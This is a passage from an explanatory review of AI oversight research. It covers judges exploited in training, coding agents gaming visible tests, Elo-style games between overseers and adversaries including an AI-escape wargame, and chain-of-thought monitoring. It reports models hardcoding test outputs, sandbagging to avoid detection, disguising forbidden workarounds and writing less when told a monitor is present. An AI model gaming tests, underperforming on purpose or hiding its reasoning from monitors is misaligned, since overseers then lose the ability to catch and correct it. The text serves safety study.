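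This result could mean that answer-only judges train better policies, or only that they train policies that suit an answer-only gold judge. The researchers had a much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, each pairing a policy trained by an answer-only judge with one trained by a reasoning judge. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 pairs, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. The paper calls this inconclusive, and 80 comparisons can't exclude a modest advantage. But the gold judge's ratings imply that the answer-only policy would win about 60 of the 80, or 75%, which is well outside that interval. The larger model had different instructions, and if its judgments were noisier, that would pull any result toward 50%. Even so, the gold ratings probably exaggerate the answer-only judges' advantage.

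In Liu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, reasoning judges led to higher gold scores than judges that didn't reason. Their gold judge did reason, and the successful small judges had copied its reasoning. In both studies, the more successful kind of judge resembled the gold judge, as one would expect if exploits that fool one judge also fool similar judges.

Accuracy on a fixed set is of some use for choosing a judge, since in Wang's results a judge's AUC was related to how deeply a policy fooled it. Those judges were off-the-shelf models with AUCs from 0.68 to 0.89, a range wide enough to show the effect of large differences in ability. Judges fine-tuned for the job may differ by only a few points, in which case the particular errors each one makes probably matter more than overall accuracy.

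### Why stronger coding agents do better against tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger coding agents exploited their tests less than weaker ones did, which is evidence against the idea that stronger policies exploit every imperfect score more. Coding agents are a good test of that idea because developers often check their work only by running automated tests. The agents were given 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. They could run a visible set of tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. A hidden set checked whether the same features worked in combination, as the written specification required. The paper measures exploitation by the hacking gap, which is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

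Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so its hacking gap was close to its failure rate on the hidden tests. Stronger models, as measured by the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, passed more of the hidden tests and so had smaller gaps. This result mainly shows that stronger models write better programs. It doesn't show that they are less able or less inclined to exploit a test.

When Zhao and colleagues inspected programs by hand, they found few deliberate exploits and many programs whose features worked separately but not together. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping results couldn't use columns from two joined tables. An agent that leaves work unfinished in this way has not discovered a flaw in the tests.

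The clearest deliberate exploit came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had to write a C compiler. It submitted a program that recognized the visible tests and returned stored outputs, passing 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the version with the highest score on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

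Several differences between a test suite and a weaker model help explain the result. A test suite runs the program, so persuasive wording makes no difference. It also has no ability to compare with the agent's, so the capability gap is undefined. Most importantly, a correct program passes every test, as Zhao and colleagues confirmed with a reference solution for each task, so an agent that can write one has nothing to gain from an exploit. A judge, however, may reject right answers and give its highest score to a wrong one, so training can keep rewarding exploits even after the agent has learned to do the task. Pan and colleagues' hand-written rewards had the same defect, so greater skill led agents away from the real aim.

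A test suite's errors are mostly things it doesn't check, and adding tests only sometimes helps. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests of combined features, the hacking gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task. Longer searches didn't reliably shrink the gap either. In their earlier study on speeding up GPU code, the gap between success on the visible measure and in realistic use grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100.

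SpecBench also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. The compiler had passed all of the more than 900 programs in the suite used to develop it. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, because the development suite had contained only valid ones. A more capable model working toward the same suite would have had no more reason to make its compiler reject them.

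## How often does a weaker model win when it plays against a stronger one?

Training runs are slow, so studies like Wang's can compare only a few pairs of models. Games between models are much quicker because researchers need only record who wins, so they can try every pairing. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) did this with about 15 models in four games. In each game, an *overseer* tried to catch or contain an *adversary*, and the models played both roles.

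### Ratings from wins and losses

Engels and colleagues summarized the results with Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If the overseer's rating is *O* and the adversary's is *A*, then

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*A* − *O*)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its adversary should win 50% of games. If it is rated 100 points lower, it should win 36%, and at 200 points lower, 24%. At 400 points lower, the odds are ten to one against it, so it should win 9.1%, and at 800 points lower, about 1%. These predictions depend only on the difference between the two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change them.

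Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as adversary, because a model may be good at lying but bad at spotting lies. They chose the ratings that best fit the full table of wins and losses.

A separate rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, measured general ability. Ratings ranged from 1,103 for the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, to 1,377 for the strongest, a version of ChatGPT-4o. The Elo formula implies that people would prefer the strongest model's answer to the weakest's about 83% of the time.

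### From general ability to skill at one game

A model needs some minimum ability to play a game at all, and in many games there comes a point where nobody can play any better. Engels and colleagues therefore expected a curve with two plateaus. If *g* is a model's general rating, its rating at the game is

- *L*, if *g* is below a lower threshold *g*₁;
- *L* + α(*g* − *g*₁), if *g* is between the two thresholds;
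- *L* + α(*g*₂ − *g*₁), if *g* is above the upper threshold *g*₂.

The slope α is the number of points a model gains at the game for each point it gains in general ability. With a slope of 2, a model that gains 100 points in general ability gains 200 at the game, while with a slope of 0 it gains nothing.

They first tested the curve on a counting game. Two players take turns saying between one and four consecutive numbers, starting from 1, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then stopping at 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each model wrote a program, and the programs played each other. Weak models often broke the rules, and their ratings were all similarly low. Among stronger models, ratings rose roughly in a straight line with general ability, then leveled off once models wrote programs that played perfectly.

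All three stages appear only if the models tested differ enough. For each of the other games, Engels and colleagues used a statistical criterion to decide whether the data justified one plateau, two or none.

### Four games with different slopes

| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Adversary's rating as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises |
| Debate | Rises | Roughly flat |
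| Code review | Rises slightly | Rises faster |
| Wargame | Rises | Roughly flat |

In the party game Mafia, one player secretly belongs to the Mafia and removes a villager each night. By day, everyone discusses who that player might be and votes somebody out. The adversary played the Mafia member against five villagers, all played by the overseer model. General ability improved both deception and detection, but it improved detection more. Models may still have been better at deception, since detection can start from a lower level and improve faster. *WOLF* (2025), which uses a similar game, lists several earlier studies in which models lied convincingly but were poor at spotting lies.

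In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question over three rounds, and a judge, acting as the overseer, picks the winner without seeing the source text. Stronger judges were right more often, while the strength of the debaters made little difference. Engels and colleagues call this promising because it suggests that a good judge can cope with very persuasive debaters. But the adversary model argued both sides, so a more persuasive model also made a better case for the truth. These effects could cancel out, leaving the judge's accuracy about the same even if stronger debaters were much more persuasive. The main result also comes from only 20 questions. Two other sets of 20 gave similar results, but on a fourth set the strength of the judge made little difference either.

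In the code-review game, the adversary altered a working program so that it still passed its existing tests but gave a different output for at least one input. The overseer then had to say whether the program contained a hidden flaw. Overseers had the advantage, and even the strongest adversaries won only about half of their games against the weakest overseers. But adversaries' ratings rose faster with general ability than overseers' ratings did, which worried Engels and colleagues because adversaries would eventually overtake overseers.

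Stronger adversaries, however, were no better at getting working flaws past a given overseer. They won more often because they produced working flaws more often. The adversaries' steep slope therefore reflects programming skill rather than skill at concealment. The overseers' shallow slope is also hard to interpret because, as the paper describes the game, overseers saw only altered programs, so one that flagged everything would never have lost. A cautious weak overseer could therefore do as well as a more discerning strong one.

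In the wargame, an AI system tried to escape from a fictional company. The adversary and the overseer each listed five actions per simulated month for five months. A third model, always Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote what happened next and decided at the end whether the system had escaped. Better overseers won more often, but better adversaries won barely more often than weaker ones. The team's blog post, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, gives a slightly different account of the result, in which both roles improved but the adversary improved more slowly.

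Adversaries escaped often, but Engels and colleagues warn against concluding much from this, since planning an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out. Another problem is that the narrator was always Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a stronger adversary could benefit from a better plan only if that model recognized it as better.

### What the slopes say about the gap

The fitted lines have the same form as the earlier formula for the speed of hacking. Away from the plateaus,

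adversary's lead at the game = *c* + *xP* − *yJ*,

where *P* is the adversary's general rating, *J* is the overseer's, and *x* and *y* are the slopes for the two roles. If exploitability depended only on the gap, the slopes would be equal, and they weren't in any of the four games. In debate and the wargame, *x* was close to zero, which fits the view that the supervisor's own ability is what counts. In Mafia, both mattered and the overseer's mattered more. In code review, the adversary's mattered more, the opposite of what Wang found in training.

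When the slopes are unequal, the same gap in general ratings can produce different odds. Suppose that the overseer's slope, *y*, is 1, the adversary's slope, *x*, is 0.5, and two players with general ratings of 1,100 are evenly matched at the game. An overseer at 1,100 facing an adversary at 1,300 is 100 points behind at the game and wins 36% of the time. If both general ratings rise by 200 points, to 1,300 and 1,500, the overseer gains 200 points at the game and the adversary gains 100, so the overseer wins half the time. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarizes the study as showing that oversight gets less successful as the gap grows, but it omits the difference between the games.

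A later experiment casts doubt on the flat lines for adversaries. *FormalJudge* (2026) paired four sizes of Qwen 2.5 model as judges with the same four sizes as agents, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The judges read 200 deceptive and 200 honest records of each agent's work. They became less accurate as the agents got larger, and smaller judges did worse than larger ones, so both *x* and *y* in the formula were above zero. The paper's explanation is that larger agents fabricate more convincing files and reasoning. That's plausible, but overall accuracy mixes missed deception with false alarms, so it doesn't show which kind of error increased. The paper also uses these judges as the baseline for its own method based on formal verification, which it reports is more accurate.

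### Overseeing in steps

If a weak model can't oversee a very strong one directly, it might oversee a slightly stronger one. That model, once trusted, could oversee the next, and so on up to the model that developers want to control. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and used their ratings to work out when it works better than direct oversight.

Take the simple case where both slopes are 1. Let *D* be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final adversary, and divide it into *n* equal steps. Let *F* be the number of points by which the game favors the overseer when both players are equally able. In each step the adversary leads by *D*/*n* in general ability, and so by *D*/*n* − *F* at the game. The chain holds only if every step succeeds, which gives

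chance of success = [1 / (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *F*)/400))]^*n*.

For a gap of 400 points, the formula gives these results.

| Points by which the game favors the overseer | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| 400 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% |
| 800 | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% |

In the neutral game, splitting the gap in half raises the chance of winning each step from 9.1% to 24%, but the overseers must win both steps, which happens only 5.8% of the time. When the game favors the overseer by 400 points, each half-step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 57.7% of the time. A third step makes each game easier, but not by enough to offset the extra chance of failure. Engels and colleagues show that a single step is always best when the game is neutral.

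For games that strongly favor the overseer, there is a simple rule for the best number of steps. Each step then fails with a small probability of about 10^((*D*/*n* − *F*)/400), and the chain fails with about *n* times that probability. Setting the derivative with respect to *n* to zero gives

*n* = *D* × ln(10) / 400,

or one step for about every 174 points. A gap of 400 points calls for 2.3 steps, so in practice two, and a gap of 1,500 calls for 8.6, so nine.

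The slopes also affect whether a chain helps, since its benefit comes from early adversaries being easier to beat than the last one. If general ability did not improve an adversary's play, the first step would be as hard for the first overseer as facing the final model directly, and further steps could only lower the chance of success. A flat adversary line therefore helps a single overseer but removes the reason to build a chain.

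None of the games tested a chain of overseers. The calculation treats the steps as independent, but Engels and colleagues note that one step could make errors in the next more or less likely. The calculation also assumes that a model that has lost to its overseer becomes a trustworthy overseer. This assumption needs a different kind of evidence, because losing a game of Mafia doesn't make a model trustworthy.

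### The forecasts at 400 points

Engels and colleagues then used the fitted slopes from their own games in the calculation. For a general gap of 400 points, the conference abstract of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* gives success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for code review and 9.4% for the wargame. These figures assume the best number of equal steps. Another version of the paper has slightly different numbers, from 9.8% for the wargame to 51.4% for debate. According to the team's blog post, success falls to nearly zero at a gap of about 1,000 points.

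The paper's abstract summarizes this as a success rate below 52%, and *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a study of negotiations between unequal models, repeats that figure. The figure is accurate, but it describes only one of the four games, the one where oversight succeeded most often. In the other three, oversight failed more than 85% of the time.

These are extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. The code-review figure looks especially doubtful. At the widest gap that Engels and colleagues could test, overseers won about half of their games, so a 10% success rate for overseers requires the adversaries' line to keep climbing steeply beyond the data. But stronger adversaries did better only because more of their flaws worked, and that share can't exceed 100%. Suppose an overseer misses half of all working flaws. An adversary that produces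 a working flaw in 40% of its attempts wins 20% of the time, and one that produces a working flaw every time wins 50%. To win more often, it would have to hide its flaws better, and the stronger models in the study were no better at that. The curve with two plateaus allows for such a limit, but the forecasts assume that no model has reached a plateau.

In debate, a judge that guesses between the two sides is right half the time, so part of debate's lead over the other games comes from its rules. The Elo formula has no 50% floor, so it predicts that if a judge is weak enough compared with the debaters, it will almost always be wrong. That would happen only if the debaters could reliably persuade the judge to pick the wrong side.

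The forecasts could also be too optimistic. If much stronger models are better at concealment than any of the tested ones, the adversaries' lines could bend upward. Pan and colleagues saw a similar jump when some of their agents suddenly found loopholes above a certain level of skill.

### Is a chat rating a measure of ability?

Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, so a model can rise in the rankings by writing in a more appealing style. Engels and colleagues suspect that this explains why a few models played the counting game better or worse than their ratings predicted. If the ratings are a noisy measure of ability, the fitted slopes will be too shallow. But the noise should reduce both roles' slopes by the same proportion, since each model has the same general rating in both roles. It could therefore make the forecasts wrong without changing which role has the steeper slope.

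A more serious possibility is that general ability, however measured, is a poor predictor of how well a model detects lies. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, ran 14,000 games of a smaller version of Mafia with ten models. After the first night, three players remain: the Mafia member, a detective who knows who that is, and a villager who must decide which of the other two to believe. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, voted correctly 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a much more prominent model, voted correctly 50.6% of the time, about the same as guessing, and ranked below two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

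Costa and Vicente found that a short formula predicted the results of games it had not been fitted to fairly well:

log-odds that the Mafia member wins = *v*(*m* − *d*).

Here *m* is the Mafia member's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and *v* is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. Although *v* is called detection, in this model a higher value protects the villager only when the detective is the better speaker, and makes the villager easier to fool when the Mafia member is. Raising *v* from 1 to 2 cuts the Mafia member's chance of winning from 38% to 27% if *m* − *d* is −0.5, but increases it from 62% to 73% if *m* − *d* is +0.5.

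This version differs from Engels and colleagues' version, which had no detective and gave the villagers more time to work things out, so its results don't refute the upward slope for overseers in the larger game. They do suggest that a developer who picked an overseer by its general rating could choose badly.

### Adversaries that play a part

The adversaries in these games were following instructions to deceive, so an adversary's rating reflects its willingness to play the part as well as its skill. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to take part in the wargame so consistently that Engels and colleagues left it out. A model that plays along halfheartedly is harder to spot than one that refuses, and it would lower the line for adversaries. If stronger models tended to do this more, the line could look flat even though their ability to deceive was rising.

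Newer models vary widely in how willing they are to deceive. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one player knows which room is deadly and can warn the others, mislead them or keep quiet. GPT-5.6 Terra behaved deceptively in 6% of its games and Claude Opus 5 in all of them. Rates also varied within each company, from 59% to 100% among Claude models and from 6% to 90% among GPT models. Models that do deceive may do so cautiously. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analyzed 1,100 games of Among Us, which resembles Mafia, and found that agents mostly gave evasive answers instead of lying outright, and that deception rarely helped them win.

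The models that Engels and colleagues tested are long out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated all the games with newer ones. Results from similar games suggest that deception may now improve more as models get stronger than it did in those tests. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on a tournament of Werewolf, another name for Mafia, between seven models. GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games, and its rate of successful manipulation as a werewolf was 93% on both the first and second days. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 60% on the first day to 44% on the second, although it was an excellent villager. Seven models are too few to establish how much deception improves with model strength, but such a large lead is hard to reconcile with the idea that it hardly improves.

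Public leaderboards could help, but they usually combine the two roles. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes Werewolf rankings that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led in January 2026. Each model plays both villager and werewolf but has a single rating, so the rankings can't show whether deception or detection is improving faster. Ratings from games between models also don't show how well people would do in the overseer's place. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) makes this criticism of an earlier Werewolf benchmark, whose ratings compare models only with each other.

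### Prompted and trained adversaries

None of the adversaries had trained against their overseers. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that prompting may understate what a truly adversarial model could do, but say they couldn't train many of the models because their developers keep them private. A prompted adversary has to guess what will get past an overseer, whereas a trained one has had feedback on thousands of attempts. Liu and colleagues' small policy learned to fool GPT-4.1 without training against it, which its general ability would not have predicted. A flat line for prompted adversaries is therefore little reassurance about trained ones.

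Training can also help the overseer if the overseer is good enough. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites a result for Llama 3 models under a lie detector that caught 99% of deception. The rate of undetected deception fell from 34% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 14% for the 405-billion-parameter model. The pattern held as long as the detector caught at least 80% of deception.

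## Can a weaker monitor catch a stronger agent misbehaving?

Nearly everything an agent does in ordinary use is harmless, so a monitor has to catch rare misbehavior without raising too many false alarms. Judges rarely have this problem because wrong answers are common. The overseers in the code-review game did not have it either, because they saw only altered programs. A monitor has an advantage over most judges because it can often read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, although the agent may know or guess that a monitor is reading.

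### Rare misbehavior and false alarms

Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million actions, 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless actions. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms (0.9%) are real, so a person would have to check about 112 alarms for each real one.

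In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the monitor catches (its recall) and *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags, then

odds that an alarm is real = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (*r* / *f*).

For half the alarms to be real at 90% recall, *f* would have to be about 0.009%, less than a hundredth of its value in the example. Developers can lower *f* by setting a stricter threshold, but this also lowers recall. A threshold that flagged 0.01% of harmless actions might catch only 60% of harmful ones. The monitor would then raise about 160 alarms, 60 of them real, but it would miss 40 harmful actions instead of 10.

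Test scores can hide this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates monitors by g-mean², which is recall multiplied by the share of harmless cases the monitor doesn't flag. The monitor in the example would score 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89 out of 1, even though fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

How many false alarms a developer can tolerate depends on what happens after each one. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a monitor with a high false-positive rate can still be useful if the agent can easily try again. Waking a security engineer is more disruptive. OpenAI uses two layers of monitoring, the first designed to catch more than the second, and pages its security team only for the highest-priority alarms. If a second monitor had the same error rates as the one in the example and erred independently, 81 real alarms and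 about 100 false ones would get through both, so about 45% would be real. But two language models would probably flag many of the same harmless actions, in which case the second would remove fewer false alarms.

OpenAI's figures suggest that serious alarms are rare. The company had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each redo the final turn of 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) for behavior that a reasonable user would strongly object to. It flagged neither model at the top severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Every alarm at that level outside artificial tests has so far been false.

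OpenAI identified misbehavior from the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning tends to reveal less, so fewer flags alone don't show that Astra behaved better. But if Astra had misbehaved as often as Sol, the monitor's recall would have had to fall by more than half to produce so few flags. Astra also did better in tests that measured outcomes. In simulated workplaces, without a policy telling the models when to ask for approval, Astra had a misaligned outcome in 3.4% of cases and Sol in 18.8%.

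### Why written reasoning could help a weaker monitor

Korbak and 40 colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that a model has to put long reasoning into writing. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which produce each token (a word or part of a word) by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. Results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only as text, which the model reads before producing the next token. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory.

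Reading an agent's stated plan could help a weaker monitor, because inferring the plan from the result is harder. Finding a hidden flaw in a long program may take as much skill as writing the program, but a much weaker model can understand a sentence in which the agent says it will fake the test results. Korbak and colleagues report that misbehaving models often state their intentions this openly.

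When a supervisor rewards only a model's final output, training puts no direct pressure on the model's reasoning to look good. The reasoning can therefore still contain intentions that the model has learned to keep out of its answers.

The argument holds only if several conditions are all met. The harmful act must require long reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues think likely for sabotage or escape but call an open question in general. The reasoning must stay in language that others can read, and long training on outcomes alone may cause it to drift. It must also include the incriminating steps of a plan, since a model could write out only the harmless ones and do the rest internally. Developers must avoid rewarding reasoning for looking safe, and even rewarding answers for looking good puts some pressure on the reasoning, since the same weights produce both. Finally, the agent must be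 unable to disguise its reasoning, and its architecture must not let it do long calculations anywhere else.

The chain of thought doesn't have to be a complete record of the agent's reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) allows hidden reasoning about harmless tasks, as long as dangerous reasoning is visible.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish cases where a model has to write out its reasoning to succeed from cases where it only tends to. When the model only tends to, a monitor reading the reasoning can still catch misbehavior, but finding nothing is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

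Most of these conditions concern the agent, but monitoring can also fail because of the monitor. *Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It*, a workshop paper, derives two requirements: the reasoning must contain enough information about the behavior in question, and the monitor must be able to extract it, which is the only requirement a more capable monitor can help meet.

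### Do more capable agents reveal less?

Two studies appear to disagree about whether more capable models are harder to monitor. *MonitorBench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,514 test cases across 19 tasks and found that more capable models tended to be harder to monitor. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) found that larger models depend more on their written reasoning.

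Xin gave 25 open-weight models a puzzle in which four letters sit in four boxes and the model must track a series of swaps, writing down the arrangement after each one. Suppose the boxes hold A, B, C, D and the first swap exchanges the first two letters, giving B, A, C, D. Xin replaced one of the model's written arrangements with a wrong one, say C, A, B, D, and let the model continue. If the next swap exchanges the last two letters, a model that relies on the text writes C, A, D, B, while one that has kept track internally writes B, A, D, C.

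Among Qwen3 models, the final answer followed the planted error 16–18% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 97–100% of the time at 14 billion. Some of that rise is because small models are bad at the puzzle, and a model that can't track swaps can't carry an error forward correctly either. When Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to that point, the smallest Qwen3 models still followed the error only 39–44% of the time.

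The same experiment suggests how both findings can be true. When Xin asked models to answer without written steps, no capable model did better than chance on problems with four or more swaps. But on problems with only two swaps, accuracy rose with model size, from 9% to 58% among post-trained Qwen3 models. Larger models were learning to solve short problems without writing out the steps, but they still needed to write them out for longer problems.

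Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, where the first needs one step of reasoning, the second needs two successive steps, and so on up to ten. A model that can do two steps internally has to write out its reasoning on eight of the tasks, while a model that can do six has to on only four. The stronger model will look less monitorable on average, even if it relies on its written reasoning as heavily as the weaker model does on those four. *MonitorBench* also found that monitorability was higher when a task required the model to reason through the deciding factors, which fits this explanation.

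The two studies also measured different things. Xin tested whether the answer depends on the written steps, while *MonitorBench* tested whether the text reveals what drove the answer. An agent could depend on every line of its reasoning and still leave out why it preferred one conclusion. Earlier experiments had found perfect or nearly perfect monitorability when the reasoning was necessary, but *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases where the monitor still missed an influence on the agent. Necessity therefore helps monitoring, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent writes down what influenced it.

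Xin's largest model had 14 billion parameters, the puzzle was artificial, and the task gave the models nothing to hide, so the results provide little evidence of how much today's leading models can do without writing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this for Astra with competition mathematics problems, measuring a problem's length by the time a person needs to solve it. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell to 50% at a length of 3.6 minutes, and Astra's at 30.9 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. If the increase is real, Astra can do many tasks internally that Sol had to write out. More capable agents can also attempt longer tasks, so the important question for safety is whether the dangerous tasks remain too long to do without writing.

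### Changing one model at a time

OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor both itself and Astra on the same tests, which shows the effect of changing only the agent. The monitor saw only the agent's reasoning in one version, only its actions and final outputs in another, and everything in a third.

When the monitor saw only the reasoning, it did worse with Astra than with Sol at most reasoning lengths, though the difference shrank when the reasoning was long. The difference arose mostly because Astra wrote less, left out or weakened the evidence, and produced more chains of thought that were empty or nearly so. A more capable monitor than Sol couldn't recover evidence that Astra never wrote down. On one set of coding tasks, however, the monitor missed more of Astra's cheating even when both models' reasoning was equally short, mainly because of where the monitor drew the line between acceptable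 and suspicious behavior. Astra also tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code cleanup. A better monitor might have caught more of those cases.

When the monitor saw only actions, it did better with Astra than with Sol. In one test, this was because Astra hid its violation less skillfully, though it was no less intent on hiding it. When the monitor saw everything, Astra was again generally harder to monitor. This comparison involves only two agents, and one of them, Sol, was also the monitor. Sol may find its own style of reasoning easier to interpret, which would exaggerate the difference.

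Using a different monitor on the same reasoning can make little difference. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested whether five combinations of monitor and instructions could detect a nudge's influence in the reasoning of seven models, using cases where the nudge had shifted the model's answer. When the nudge was implicit, detection rates ranged from 4% to 23% in one setting and from 14% to 20% in another. At least one of the five combinations detected the influence in only 27% and 21% of these cases, compared with 88% and 62% when the nudge was explicit.

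*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* found a similar limit on nine tasks chosen because the reasoning omits or misrepresents what drove the behavior. Leading models with carefully optimized instructions often did no better than chance, and so did human reviewers.

*RSI Control* (2026) tested several agents against several monitors. The same agent was the hardest to catch for every monitor, and monitors were better at detecting misbehavior when they had access to the agents' reasoning.

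The agent clearly affects the results here, more than the policy did in Wang's training experiments, but much of its effect comes from how much it writes down. A weak monitor may find it easier to oversee a capable agent that reasons at length than a less capable one that writes little, so the capability gap alone is a poor guide to how well the monitor will do.

### When the agent tries to evade its monitor

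OpenAI compared Astra with Sol without changing what either agent revealed to the monitor. It also measured how well Astra can control its reasoning on request, for example by writing only in lowercase. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. A model that can't control its reasoning would struggle to hide anything in it, though having that control is not in itself evasion.

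OpenAI then instructed both models to underperform on a multiple-choice test, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the reasoning still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which sees the whole record but isn't designed specifically for this behavior, caught almost none of either model's deliberate mistakes, whether or not the model was told to avoid detection. A deliberate wrong answer looks much like an honest mistake, so the actions give the monitor little evidence.

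Sabotage leaves more evidence. In one set of tests, a monitor that saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning missed almost nothing. But OpenAI built that monitor to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms, so the company couldn't use it unchanged on ordinary traffic, where nearly every action is harmless. The production system has to be more selective, and it sometimes rated Astra's sabotage too low a priority to page the security team.

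Astra did much worse at hiding reasoning that it needed to write down. OpenAI gave it mathematics problems to solve secretly during coding work, choosing ones that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with the full record detected it every time. The result supports the argument from necessity, although this monitor's task was easier than most because it was looking for irrelevant mathematics. OpenAI concludes that evasion is probably limited mostly to tasks that don't need written reasoning. If AISI's measurement is right, the set of such tasks has grown considerably.

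These tests mainly show what a model can do, but one result gives some evidence of what it is inclined to do. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target, a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI merely mentioned that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote much less, and the monitor caught substantially fewer successful attacks. A monitor with the full record still caught them all. But mentioning the monitor made little difference in the multiple-choice test.

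Keeping the monitor secret may not work for long. *Opening the Box Changes the Cat* (2026) found that agents can infer even from weak and ambiguous signs that their reasoning is being monitored. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, was especially good at this.

### What developers can preserve

Knowing the cause of the decline would help developers reverse it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't significantly reward or penalize Astra's reasoning directly. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, in correlation with its ability to work without writing out its reasoning. Another possible cause is training with flawed rewards. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that such training can make reasoning less monitorable, so a weak reward model could both teach a policy to misbehave and make the misbehavior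 harder to detect.

Astra's architecture is more contentious. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which run information through some of the same layers repeatedly and so can do more steps before writing anything. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might extend the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. That statement doesn't cover Astra's greater ability to work without writing, which one would expect an architecture with more internal steps to improve.

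The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that technical and commercial pressures could take away the ability to monitor models' reasoning, and it calls for standards to measure how monitorable that reasoning is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators for developers to publish, covering the quality of the reasoning and how well monitors perform when they use it. The paper's audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four.

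Monitorability tests could themselves mislead developers. When OpenAI prompted Astra to be less monitorable, a monitor caught less of its cheating on a standard monitorability test, but prompting it to be more monitorable didn't help the monitor catch more. Even without raising its score, a model could mislead developers by reasoning openly during tests and revealing less in use.

OpenAI has extended monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools, and is investigating monitors that read a model's internal activations. It says it won't let monitorability decline further beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models stay aligned in unfamiliar situations. The system card gives no figure for that limit.

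## Does a critic that argues back protect a weaker judge?

In *debate*, a second model attacks an answer before the judge decides, so the judge doesn't have to find the flaws alone. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. They hoped that a judge could follow an argument between two models more capable than itself, and that telling the truth would be the best way to win. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for its answer unopposed.

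### Why one objection can be enough

An argument holds only if every step holds, so a critic needs to find just one bad step. The judge can then check that step instead of the whole answer.

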